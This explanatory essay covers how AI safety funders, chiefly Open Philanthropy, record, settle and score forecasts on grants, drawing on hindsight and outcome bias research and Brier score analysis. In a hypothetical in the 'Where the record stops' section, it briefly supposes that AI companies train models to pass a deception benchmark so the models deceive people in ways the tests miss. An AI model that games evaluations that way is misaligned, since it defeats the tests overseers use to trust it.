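# Recording forecasts when AI safety grants and projects are approved, so that they can be scored later

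## What does writing down a forecast at decision time protect against?

A grant forecast is a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated time, such as "70% that the team releases its software by June 2028." It is written down and dated when a funder decides on a grant, then kept in the funder's prediction log. Once the deadline has passed, someone settles the forecast, which means deciding whether the event happened, and scores it. Some funders and project leaders in AI safety (research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) do this, including Open Philanthropy, a large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. They do it because people remember their own expectations badly and err in a predictable direction.

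Suppose a foundation gives $300,000 to a small team to build a detector for deception by language models. As a side project, the team plans a benchmark, a standard set of tests that others can use to evaluate their own detectors. Three years later, the detector has failed, but two AI companies use the benchmark. The programme officer who approved the grant tells her board that she always expected the benchmark to be the part that mattered. She believes this, but when she approved the grant, she would have put the chance of any company using the benchmark at about one in five. Because she didn't write down a forecast, neither she nor the board will ever discover that she has misremembered.

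### Misremembering what one expected

Psychologists call her mistake hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff published the experiments that started this research in 1975. He had students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and assign probabilities to four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, which was false for three of them. In all 24 comparisons across his materials, people who had read that an ending happened gave it a higher probability than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

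He then told new participants an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They could hardly do it, and the difference fell only to 9.2 points. The announced ending also changed which facts in the passage seemed important. Readers who believed the British had won gave weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution from early defeats, while readers who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered little.

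A funder's position is slightly different, because the funder once held an expectation and is trying to recall it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested this kind of recall in *I Knew It Would Happen*. In 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did not mention a second round. After the trips, they asked the same students to write down the numbers they had given, reconstructing any they had forgotten, and then to mark which events they believed had happened.

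About three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher numbers than they had for events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when they were asked to recall their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% mostly remembered lower numbers, which could be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the median answers. On those lines, a forecast of 30% was remembered as roughly 65% if the student thought the event had happened, and as roughly 26% if not. The study was small (116 students in the pooled analysis), and many students missed the second session.

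Fischhoff and Beyth also asked some students who had made no forecasts beforehand what they would have predicted. Hindsight skewed their answers about as much as it skewed the recollections of students who had made forecasts. There is therefore little sign that making a forecast protects the memory of it, so funders have to rely on the written record for that protection.

Philip Tetlock, who studies political judgement, got a similar result with experts, over a period closer to the length of a grant. In 1988 he asked them for the probability that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. In 1992 and 1993 he asked them to recall their answers. On average they recalled a probability 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given, according to a passage from his book in the newspaper column *I Thought Sunak Would Be PM. Here's What I Got Wrong*.

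Misremembering forecasts also makes it harder to learn from them. In the Nixon study, students believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Surprises like these can help people forecast better, but when the students recalled their forecasts, hardly any event they remembered putting below 30% seemed to have happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a person who gave an event a 30% chance, remembers giving it 50%, and resolves to be better prepared for events that are 50% likely, which leaves them unprepared for the next event they give 30%.

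The general size of hindsight bias is not fully settled, but two meta-analyses roughly agree. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of .17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an effect of .39 standard deviations. The correlation of .17 converts to about .35 on that scale. Both reviews found larger effects for general-knowledge ("almanac") questions, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories, which are closer to what a funder deals with.

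Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, finding an effect of .60 standard deviations in 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference among 431 Brazilians. A 2024 study by Pinto also failed, but it is so similar to the Seda study in topic and result that the two may share data. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 study of how people judge research findings, which is closer to grant-making, and found an effect of .40 in 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The Brazilian experiment is a reason to be cautious about the 1975 numbers. However, it asked people to imagine not knowing an answer, and none of them had an earlier forecast to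 recall, so it provides little evidence about the Nixon result.

The evidence seems firm that trying to avoid hindsight bias does not help. Guilbault and colleagues found that effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but it offers some hope for helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective. A stored forecast does part of that reconstruction for them. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* reports that the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt applied this idea to their own field by launching a platform that collects predictions of a study's results before the study begins.

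### Judging the decision by its result

Even if the programme officer had a perfect memory, her board could still treat her unfairly because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out and not by what the decision maker could know at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students were told this risk in both versions of the case, but their average rating of the decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

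Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but had still shown the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, though all four had rated the successes higher.

In the medical cases, a death could be evidence of a mistake, because doctors know things that a short description leaves out. A further experiment avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing to know beyond the stated odds. In one case, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated that choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he refused it. Participants rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

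Twenty students is a very small sample, but a larger study has replicated the result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, publicly registered their analysis plan, then repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer what percentage of patients die from the operation. They rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The effect was larger than in the original, but the comparison is rough because the replication used one scenario and a changed design.

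That last point weakens the case for recording forecasts. Everyone in the study had just confirmed the odds, yet they still rated the decision lower when the patient died. A funder should not expect a recorded forecast of "20%" to eliminate its board's outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, since a bad result then suggests bad information or bad thinking. A written record leaves the judge little reason to guess what the decision maker knew. Outcomes across a series of similar decisions also give information about the odds, and a log of many forecasts provides such a series. Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing decisions that turn out badly from the decision maker's point of view at the time. Without a record, this depends on memories that hindsight bias has already altered. Decisions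 that turn out well deserve the same analysis, because a lucky grant can mislead a funder as much as an unlucky one.

### Why AI safety grants are exposed

None of these experiments involved AI safety or grants, so applying their results to AI safety funders is an inference. But the conditions that encourage the two biases are common in AI safety funding.

A grant that supports someone through a doctorate, or pays for research on regulation, may take years to produce results. The Nixon students' memories of their forecasts seemed less accurate after months than after two weeks, and Tetlock's experts misremembered theirs badly after four or five years.

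Success is also hard to see. Much of the work aims to prevent a disaster, and if none comes, nobody can tell whether a particular grant helped or the danger was small to begin with. Evaluators then judge the grant by what they can see, such as papers, citations, adoption by companies or the grantee's next job. These all depend partly on luck, so using them to judge the funding decision can lead to outcome bias.

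People also change their minds about the same work. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI models do what people want. The method trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It then became a standard part of training commercial chatbots, and people in the field have argued since about whether the early work reduced the danger or mostly sped up the industry. Someone who backed it early could sincerely remember expecting the benefit, or having doubts all along, depending on which view currently prevails.

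### Three things to write down

The officer in the hypothetical case could have recorded a probability, a success criterion or her reasons, and each would have revealed a different mistake.

She might have written a probability, such as "20% that at least one AI company uses the benchmark within three years." That would directly contradict a later claim of "I always expected it." It is also the only one of the three that gives a numerical score, which lets a funder combine scores from hundreds of otherwise unrelated grants, but it doesn't explain why she thought so.

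A success criterion is a result fixed in advance that will count as success, failure or a reason to stop. A funder might write, "If the detector does not beat a simple baseline on an unfamiliar model within two years, we will not renew." This prevents her from deciding afterwards that the benchmark had been the goal, which a probability about the benchmark would not prevent. But the criterion alone doesn't show what she expected. She might have given the detector a 10% chance and thought that chance worth funding, in which case missing the target would not reflect badly on her judgment. She can record her expectation by adding one number, the probability that the detector will meet the target.

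The funder might have written these reasons: "We are funding this for the detector. The team lead has built similar tools before, and the benchmark is a bonus." Written reasons let a later reader notice when a grant succeeded in a way nobody expected. They also record which facts seemed important at the time, a judgment that Fischhoff's participants changed once they knew the outcome. But reasons can be too vague to be useful. A funder who writes only sentences like "A strong team in a promising area" has recorded very little, because they are compatible with every possible result.

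### Scoring the numbers

Funders who record probabilities usually check them in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

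Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Here are four forecasts that the officer might have made, with the numbers she might recall three years later.

| Event | Written at the time | Happened? | Squared gap | Remembered | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team hires two researchers within six months | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
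| Team releases the benchmark within 18 months | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Detector beats a simple baseline on an unfamiliar model within two years | 60% | No | 0.36 | 40% | 0.16 |
| At least one AI company uses the benchmark within three years | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.275** | | **0.115** |

Her real forecasts score slightly worse than saying 50% every time, but the forecasts she remembers score rather well. No single memory in the table is off by more than the average error among Tetlock's experts, yet together these errors leave her with little reason to change how she forecasts, even though she has something to learn.

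The score squares the error so that anyone who wants a low score does best by writing the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by writing 70%, 0.25 by writing either 50% or 90%, and 0.30 by writing 100%.

Four forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster. Removing the one about companies using the benchmark would improve her score from 0.275 to about 0.15. Judging calibration takes even more forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% chance, the probability that between five and nine of them happen is over 90%, so a count of five doesn't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

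Good calibration can also take little skill. If 60% of the events in a funder's log come true, a forecaster who writes 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24, but doesn't help the funder choose between grants. A colleague who writes 90% for half of the events and 30% for the other half, and is right about those frequencies, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.15. The improvement of 0.09 is resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones.

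### Where the record stops

These records establish what the officer expected, but not what the result was worth. A critic on her board might believe that the companies now train their models to pass the benchmark, so that the models deceive people in ways the tests miss, while the officer thinks the benchmark is the best thing the foundation ever paid for. They could agree that she wrote 20%, that two companies use the benchmark and that her forecast scored poorly, and still disagree about whether the grant did any good. The log also wouldn't show whether the companies would have built a similar test without the grant. The events that people can specify in advance are mostly milestones, and reaching a milestone can be a poor measure of whether danger has fallen.

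A funder can try to avoid this problem by forecasting its own later judgement, such as "40% that in five years our staff will rate this among our best ten grants." That forecast can be scored like any other. But the staff will know how the grants turned out when they rate them, so they will be as prone to outcome bias as the participants in Baron and Hershey's experiments.

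## How does a funder attach forecasts to a grant?

Open Philanthropy began attaching numerical forecasts to its grants in early 2016. Staff already had expectations about each grant, and Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* says the aim was to make these explicit so that staff could check them later. One of the first forecasts came with a $500,000 grant to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who found that experts misremembered their forecasts about the Soviet Union. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* gives a 50% chance that a project to turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers would convert at least five more by the end of 2016.

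Luke Muehlhauser was in charge of improving forecasting at the funder when he wrote *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that October. Muehlhauser (2016) explained that staff published some of these early forecasts and kept others private, and that the funder was encouraging predictions without doing much to ensure that anyone could measure them later.

### From write-up to calibration chart

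*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes the process the funder was using by 2022 in all its fields, from farm animal welfare to AI safety. The staff member investigating a grant writes an internal document that sets out the case for the grant, any doubts, and the practical details. The document has an optional section for predictions, with a suggestion to look through the other sections for expectations or worries that could become forecasts. Investigators who fill it in write between three and eight forecasts.

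Each forecast gets a row in a table, with columns for the probability, the event, the date, the eventual score and any comments on the score. The event can be a yes-or-no outcome or a range, such as "between two and five hires." The instructions are to give a calendar date rather than a phrase like "in one year."

Prieto showed a sample table of forecasts in a June 2022 talk, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, at a workshop run by the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The table gave the institute an 80% chance of hiring at least two postdocs by 1 July 2022, a 60% chance of publishing at least three peer-reviewed papers on population ethics, and a 40% chance of running a workshop on forecasting existential risk. The last forecast was already scored "True", with a comment noting that Prieto was at the workshop.

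If the funder approves the grant, it copies the table into its prediction log, a Salesforce database. The forecasts start in the write-up because, as Prieto explains, the funder can't make busy investigators switch to a separate app. Only approved grants reach the log, so most entries are in effect conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of what will happen if the grant is made.

When a grant comes up for renewal, the investigator settles the old forecasts while gathering information about how the work went. If nobody proposes a renewal, the funder asks the investigator to settle them once they come due. The investigator marks each forecast "True," "False" or "Not Assessed."

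The person who wrote a forecast usually also judges whether it came true, because the events tend to be details that only the grantee and its main contact at the funder would know. Prieto warns that investigators might pick easy events or read ambiguous ones in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. Waiting for grant renewals also delays scoring. In March 2022, 487 of the 2,850 forecasts in the log were past their dates but had no score.

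The scores then go into a calibration chart for each investigator and each team. The chart groups forecasts by probability, such as those between 65% and 75%, and shows what share came true, with a bar showing how uncertain that share is. Prieto's method for the funder's overall chart starts by treating every underlying frequency as equally likely. If five out of ten forecasts of 70% came true, this method gives a 90% interval from about 27% to 73%, which is too wide to show overconfidence. If 50 out of 100 came true, the interval would shrink to roughly 42% to 58%, and the investigator should start giving lower probabilities.

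The 2022 charts did not include Brier scores, though Prieto hoped to add them. An investigator whose forecasts barely distinguished between what would and wouldn't happen could therefore still have had a chart that looked perfect.

The practice has outlasted the funder's old name. According to Coefficient Giving, its grantmakers often make probabilistic predictions about the outcomes of grants.

### What different forecasts can reveal

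Many of the forecasts are about what a grantee will do. Prieto gives the example of a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Forecasts like this are easy to settle and test whether the investigator judged the team's competence and timetable correctly, but they don't show whether the new staff did anything useful.

Forecasts are also harder to settle when the investigator combines several outputs in one. Another example gives a 60% chance that a grantee will hire analysts and support staff within three months, and two or three senior associates and a communications person within six to nine months. If the communications person arrives in month ten and everyone else is on time, the forecast is false, and the log records a nearly perfect hiring round the same way as a failed one.

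Some forecasts include a claim about who deserves the credit. One predicted that an animal welfare group would "play a lead role" in securing more than 20 new cage-free commitments by the end of 2019. This wording is closer to what the funder wanted to know than a simple count of commitments would be, but it is harder to score because someone has to judge whether the group played a lead role.

Other forecasts are about the wider world, such as a 20% chance that researchers would test a COVID-19 vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers before July 2022. An outsider could check the outcome in public records. The forecast tests how well the investigator understands the field, but it is much weaker evidence about the grantee, since the trial could happen without the grantee's help.

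Funders can also forecast their own decisions, as in "[80% chance that] we will want to renew [this grant]." These forecasts take very little extra work to score, because the funder has to make the decision anyway. The decision also reflects successes and failures that nobody listed as milestones. But renewals depend on the funder's budget and priorities as well as on the grantee's work, and the investigator who predicted the renewal is often the one who recommends it. A funder could therefore predict its renewals accurately even if it renews grants that aren't working.

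Forecasts about a funder's future analyses can also be impossible to score because the funder lacks the data to update its analysis in time. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) gives an example from global health. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, funded a water chlorination programme in January 2022. It gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate would put the programme's cost-effectiveness at or above "6x to 8x" that of giving people cash. GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update its estimate by then, so nobody could score the forecast. The threshold was also ambiguous, because it's unclear whether an estimate of 7x would have met it.

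A funder can forecast an expert's opinion to cover the quality of research, which a list of hires or papers mostly misses. Prieto gives the example of a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Such forecasts seem well suited to AI safety, which has few public measures of quality. However, the expert's opinion depends on taste as well as on the work, and outcome bias can distort it. If the log doesn't name the expert, the funder can also choose a sympathetic one later.

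### The forecast for the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped that the Center would draw more researchers into AI safety, let those already in the field spend more time on it, and establish AI safety as part of mainstream AI research.

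The funder published one forecast, a 50% chance that two years later the Center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's "relevant technical advisors" would consider it to have "a reasonably good reputation in the field."

Combining the two conditions in one forecast hides how likely the investigator thought each was. If the conditions are independent, 50% could mean a 71% chance of meeting each, or a 91% chance of meeting the reputation condition and a 55% chance of meeting the spending one. A score of "False" wouldn't show which condition had failed.

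The spending condition is close to measurable, but it doesn't specify whether the $2 million covers the past twelve months, a calendar year or the rate of spending in August 2018. Meeting it also depends heavily on fundraising. The grant averages about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought a fully funded Center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision. A large award could have helped the Center spend more than $2 million whether or not its research was going well.

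The reputation condition is much looser. Only one adviser had to approve, and the page doesn't give the advisers' names or number. If each adviser independently had a 50% chance of approving, the condition would have a 50% chance of being met with one adviser and a 94% chance with four. Real advisers talk to each other and read the same papers, so the difference would be smaller, but the funder could still have made the condition easier to meet by asking more people. "The field" could also mean either AI safety or AI in general, and a safety centre can presumably earn a good reputation more easily among safety researchers.

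This forecast, like any forecast of 50%, earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Writing 50% isn't dishonest, and a large set of such forecasts can help test calibration. But this was the only published forecast for a grant of more than $5 million, and the funder could learn very little about its judgement from it.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a score for the 2016 forecast. Its page announcing the Center's renewal has neither a score nor a new forecast. Staff may have settled the 2016 forecast privately, since the renewal process later came to include settling old forecasts.

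The forecast probably turned out false. According to published figures, the Center spent $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019, so it seems to have reached the target about a year late. That conclusion might change if the figures leave out money that professors held separately for related research. Planned budgets would be a poor basis for scoring the forecast, because an estimate from late 2018 put the Center's 2019 budget at around $3 million, about $1 million more than the published spending.

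The reputation condition, however, was probably met. In Open Philanthropy's 2017 staff suggestions for donors, programme officer Daniel Dewey wrote that, of the AI safety papers he knew of, the Center's *Inverse Reward Design* had been best received by mainstream academics. NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, had accepted it for an oral presentation. Dewey also wrote that, according to the Center's researchers, many applicants to Berkeley's AI doctoral programme were naming safety as a possible focus.

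In *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, later recommended the Center and credited its researchers with "a very strong reputation in the field." This praise adds little independent evidence, because Founders Pledge relied on current and former Open Philanthropy staff for the recommendation and deferred to Dewey on technical research.

If this reading is right, the forecast failed because the Center's budget grew slowly, even though the Center was gaining academic standing as quickly as the funder had hoped. A log containing only "50%, False" would mislead a later reader.

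Here is how the funder could have split up the forecast. The probabilities are invented.

| Probability | Event | Date to settle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The Center spends at least $2 million from all sources between July 2017 and June 2018 | 31 October 2018 | Berkeley's accounts for the Center |
| 80% | At least two of three advisers named in the log rate its reputation among machine learning academics at 4 or 5 out of 5 | 31 August 2018 | Written answers, collected separately |
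| 65% | At least five doctoral students supervised by Center faculty give AI safety as their main research topic | 31 August 2018 | A list from the Center, checked with the students |
| 70% | Open Philanthropy approves a further grant to the Center of at least $1 million | 31 August 2021 | The funder's grants database |

The first two numbers are compatible with the original 50%. The chance of both outcomes happening is 48% if they're unrelated, and somewhat higher if a good reputation attracts money. If the Center then missed the spending target but impressed the advisers, the squared gaps would be 0.36 and 0.04, and the investigator would learn to be more careful about budgets. The third forecast is about drawing people into the field, a main reason for the grant that the original forecast left out.

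The $1 million minimum in the last row prevents a small top-up from counting as a renewal. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists a $200,000 supplement in November 2019, which would have made "we will fund the Center again" true. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, the actual renewal came in January 2021 and was for $11,955,246 over five years, which includes a later update.

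Sensible thresholds are easier to choose now than they were in 2016, so the rewrite isn't a fair measure of how well the staff did. But separating the two conditions and naming the advisers didn't require hindsight.

### How GiveWell and Founders Pledge do it

GiveWell also began recording forecasts around 2016 and puts them on its public grant pages, where anyone can compare the wording with what happened. The table in GiveWell (2018), on a grant for research into forecasting, has columns for the probability, the prediction and the deadline. Its first row gives a 90% chance that the researcher will produce a paper by the end of 2019. A table in GiveWell (2025) adds a column for the outcome. Neither table has a column for who will settle the forecast or what evidence they will use.

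The 2025 page is about $72,000 that GiveWell paid the company Good Judgment Inc. to forecast US foreign aid. GiveWell gave a 20% chance that the forecasts would lead it to make at least one grant decision differently by March 2026. This is a sensible question to ask about a purchase of information, but to answer it, the staff have to work out what they would have decided without the forecasts, and Fischhoff's participants were bad at a similar task. The staff could make this easier by writing down their provisional decisions before reading the forecasts.

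Some of GiveWell's older entries are more detailed. For a 2017 grant to the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, two staff members gave separate probabilities, 33% and 55%, that Nepal would ban at least one of the three pesticides most often used in suicides. Recording both numbers preserves a disagreement that an average of 44% would have hidden. Both forecasts were conditional on the charity starting work in Nepal, so neither forecaster would lose points if it never did.

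In its guide for its own researchers, Founders Pledge asks for falsifiable, highly specific questions, so that someone can score the answers. It acknowledges that such questions tend to be narrow, while decision makers often want to know something broad, such as whether US-China competition will intensify. One remedy in the guide is to forecast several specific indicators of the broad question. For US-China tension, these included trade, visas for Chinese nationals, public opinion and Chinese flights into allied airspace. According to the guide, nobody has tested such methods extensively.

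Splitting the Center's forecast into four applies much the same idea to a grant. Tetlock calls such groups of questions "question clusters." According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he discussed them with its staff in March 2016, five months before the Center's grant. A cluster can still fail to measure what matters if its indicators are poor. For example, five students might list AI safety as their topic because it attracts funding, and then do work that helps nobody.

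### What a usable entry contains

Vague wording and missing evidence often make old forecasts useless. Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that many were too imprecise to judge. Even for precise forecasts, the information needed to settle them could be hard to find. Most grant forecasts cover shorter periods, but staff leave and grantees close, so it helps to decide in advance where the evidence will come from.

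Here is a full entry for the spending forecast, again with invented details.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Grant | Center for Human-Compatible AI, launch funding |
| Forecaster and date | Lead investigator (by name), 15 August 2016 |
| Probability | 60% |
| Condition | The funder makes the grant at the proposed size. If not, the forecast is void. |
| Event | The Center spends at least $2 million between July 2017 and June 2018, including money its faculty hold for Center projects |
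| Reason | Russell expects to spend up to $2 million in the first year and is seeking other funding |
| Date to settle | 31 October 2018 |
| Source | Berkeley's accounts or, if Berkeley won't share them, a signed statement from the Center |
| Who settles it | A named colleague who didn't work on the grant |
| Outcome | True, false, void or impossible to tell, with the date and a copy of the evidence |
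| Changes | Dated additions, with the author and the reason. The original stays visible. |

Often only the investigator can ask the grantee for the accounts. A colleague can make the final decision about whether the forecast came true after seeing them, which reduces the risk that the investigator interprets an unclear case generously. If the evidence never arrives, the entry should stay in the log as "impossible to tell," because a funder that deletes such entries won't notice if they mostly come from its failed grants.

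A funder should not overwrite a forecast when it changes, because the original number protects against hindsight bias. Suppose the investigator learns in March 2017 that another funder has turned the Center down, and lowers the estimated chance of reaching $2 million from 60% to 35%. They should add the new number with its date and leave the 60% in place. The funder should use the 60% to judge the decision to make the grant, and the 35% to judge how well the investigator responded to news.

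The wording might need correcting too, for example if Berkeley's accounts cover a different twelve months. The investigator and the colleague should agree on the correction before either sees the spending figure, and record both versions. If the accounts are merely late, the two should keep the original date and mark the entry overdue. Moving the deadline would hide the delay, and when GiveWell reviewed its forecasts, it found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines.

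## How accurate have recorded grant forecasts been?

Two funders have published reviews of their forecasts, Open Philanthropy in June 2022 and GiveWell in November 2024. In both, events that staff considered more likely happened more often, although staff were slightly overconfident. Open Philanthropy's review combines all its fields and GiveWell works mainly on global health, so neither review gives separate results for AI safety. Applying their results to AI safety grants means assuming that those grants are about as predictable as the grants reviewed.

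### Open Philanthropy's 743 scored forecasts

By 16 March 2022, Open Philanthropy's log held 2,850 forecasts, and Prieto counts 1,345 of them as ready to score. Staff had marked 382 of these true, 361 false and 115 "Not Assessed," and the other 487 were overdue. Staff used "Not Assessed" when the wording was too vague, when checking would take too long, when a condition in the forecast was never met, or when the grant didn't go ahead. Open Philanthropy had no systematic data on which reason was most common.

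This table sorts the 743 forecasts that were scored as true or false into probability ranges. A forecast on the border between two ranges counts in the lower one, so a forecast of exactly 90% is in the 80–90% row.

| Probability given | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
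| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

With perfect calibration and no luck, the share in each row would fall within the row's range. It does in five rows, and in four others it is outside the range by four percentage points or less. In the last row it is far outside, and Prieto concludes that staff were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%. The review advises the typical forecaster to lower any probability that feels "almost certain."

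That conclusion is based on eight forecasts. If the eight events were unrelated and each had a 95% chance, three or more misses would happen less than 1% of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real. But eight forecasts give very little information about its size. The review's method gives a 90% interval from about 34% to 83% for the true frequency, and if one of the misses had been a hit, the share would have been 75%.

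There is somewhat better evidence that staff were mildly overconfident across the whole range. When Open Philanthropy posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that the shares of predictions that came true were too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top. Prieto replied with three checks. One was a straight-line fit to the ten shares. A slope of 1 would mean perfect calibration, and a lower slope would mean the probabilities were too extreme. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996. The other two checks also suggested overconfidence, but less clearly.

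An unweighted line through the ten points gives the row with eight forecasts as much influence as the row with 151. Weighting each row by its number of forecasts gives a slope of about 0.84, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to just under 1, assuming the probabilities in each row average out near its middle. If that slope is right, an investigator about to write 90% would do better to write about 84%.

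That correction won't suit every investigator, because Prieto found that calibration varied a lot between them. Another reader on the forum explained that a few overconfident forecasters could distort the overall results, because they write extreme numbers more often. Even if they make only a quarter of all forecasts, they could be responsible for half of those above 80%. A third reader suggested that investigators might write very high numbers to persuade their colleagues to support a grant. Nobody has tested either idea on the data.

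### Splitting the Brier score

The 743 forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large across so many forecasts, but the improvement is still small, at 13% of the distance from 0.25 to a perfect score of 0.

Prieto splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

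0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities in each row and the share that came true. A value of 0.004 means the typical gap is about six percentage points. This slightly overstates the problem, because chance also affects the share that comes true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same number of forecasts in each row would, on average, have a miscalibration between 0.002 and 0.003.

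Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happened, *b*, and equals *b* × (1 − *b*). Here *b* was 51%, so uncertainty rounds to 0.250, the maximum. Forecasters can reduce it only by choosing events that nearly always or nearly never happen.

Resolution measures how far the share of forecasts that came true in each row lies from the overall share of 51%. For example, 11% of the forecasts in the lowest row came true, 40 points below the overall share. That gap squared is 0.16, and the row holds 44 of the 743 forecasts, so it contributes 0.16 × 44/743, or about 0.0095. The ten rows add up to 0.037. The largest possible value is 0.25, which would require the investigators to know every outcome in advance.

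Someone could get the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, one in which about 70% happened and another in which about 32% did. That gives a funder some useful information, but not much. A large part of the resolution came from a few bold forecasts. The 85 in the 0–10% and 80–90% rows contributed about two fifths of it, while the 151 in the 40–50% row contributed less than 2%.

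Luke Muehlhauser attributes the low resolution to how little time investigators spend on each forecast. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge may be enough for good calibration, but good resolution requires gathering information about the particular event. Most of the funder's forecasts took seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending longer would be worth it, given investigators' other work.

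A reader on the forum offered a different explanation, that investigators might choose the questions they feel most uncertain about. Prieto agreed that this was possible. Resolution depends on the questions as well as the forecaster, since nobody can achieve any resolution on a series of coin flips. If haste is the problem, more research would improve the scores, but if investigators pick events that nobody could predict, they need different questions.

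The scores of individual forecasts varied widely. In the slides for the 2022 talk, Prieto reports that half of the forecasts gave at least 60% to what happened, and a quarter gave at least 75%. Another quarter did worse than a guess of 50%. The probabilities also clustered around round numbers and around 25% and 75%, as one would expect from quick estimates.

According to the slides, staff also didn't seem to be getting more accurate over time. Improving accuracy was one of the funder's main reasons for recording forecasts. It's possible that staff improved while their questions got harder, but there is no evidence of that.

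### Comparing investigators with other forecasters

The grant investigators, who scored 0.217, did about as well as untrained participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock helped to lead. According to Prieto, those participants scored 0.21 in their first year. (The original paper gives 0.42 because it uses a version of the Brier score that is twice as large for yes-or-no questions.) The community on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, averaged 0.150 on yes-or-no questions as of May 2022.

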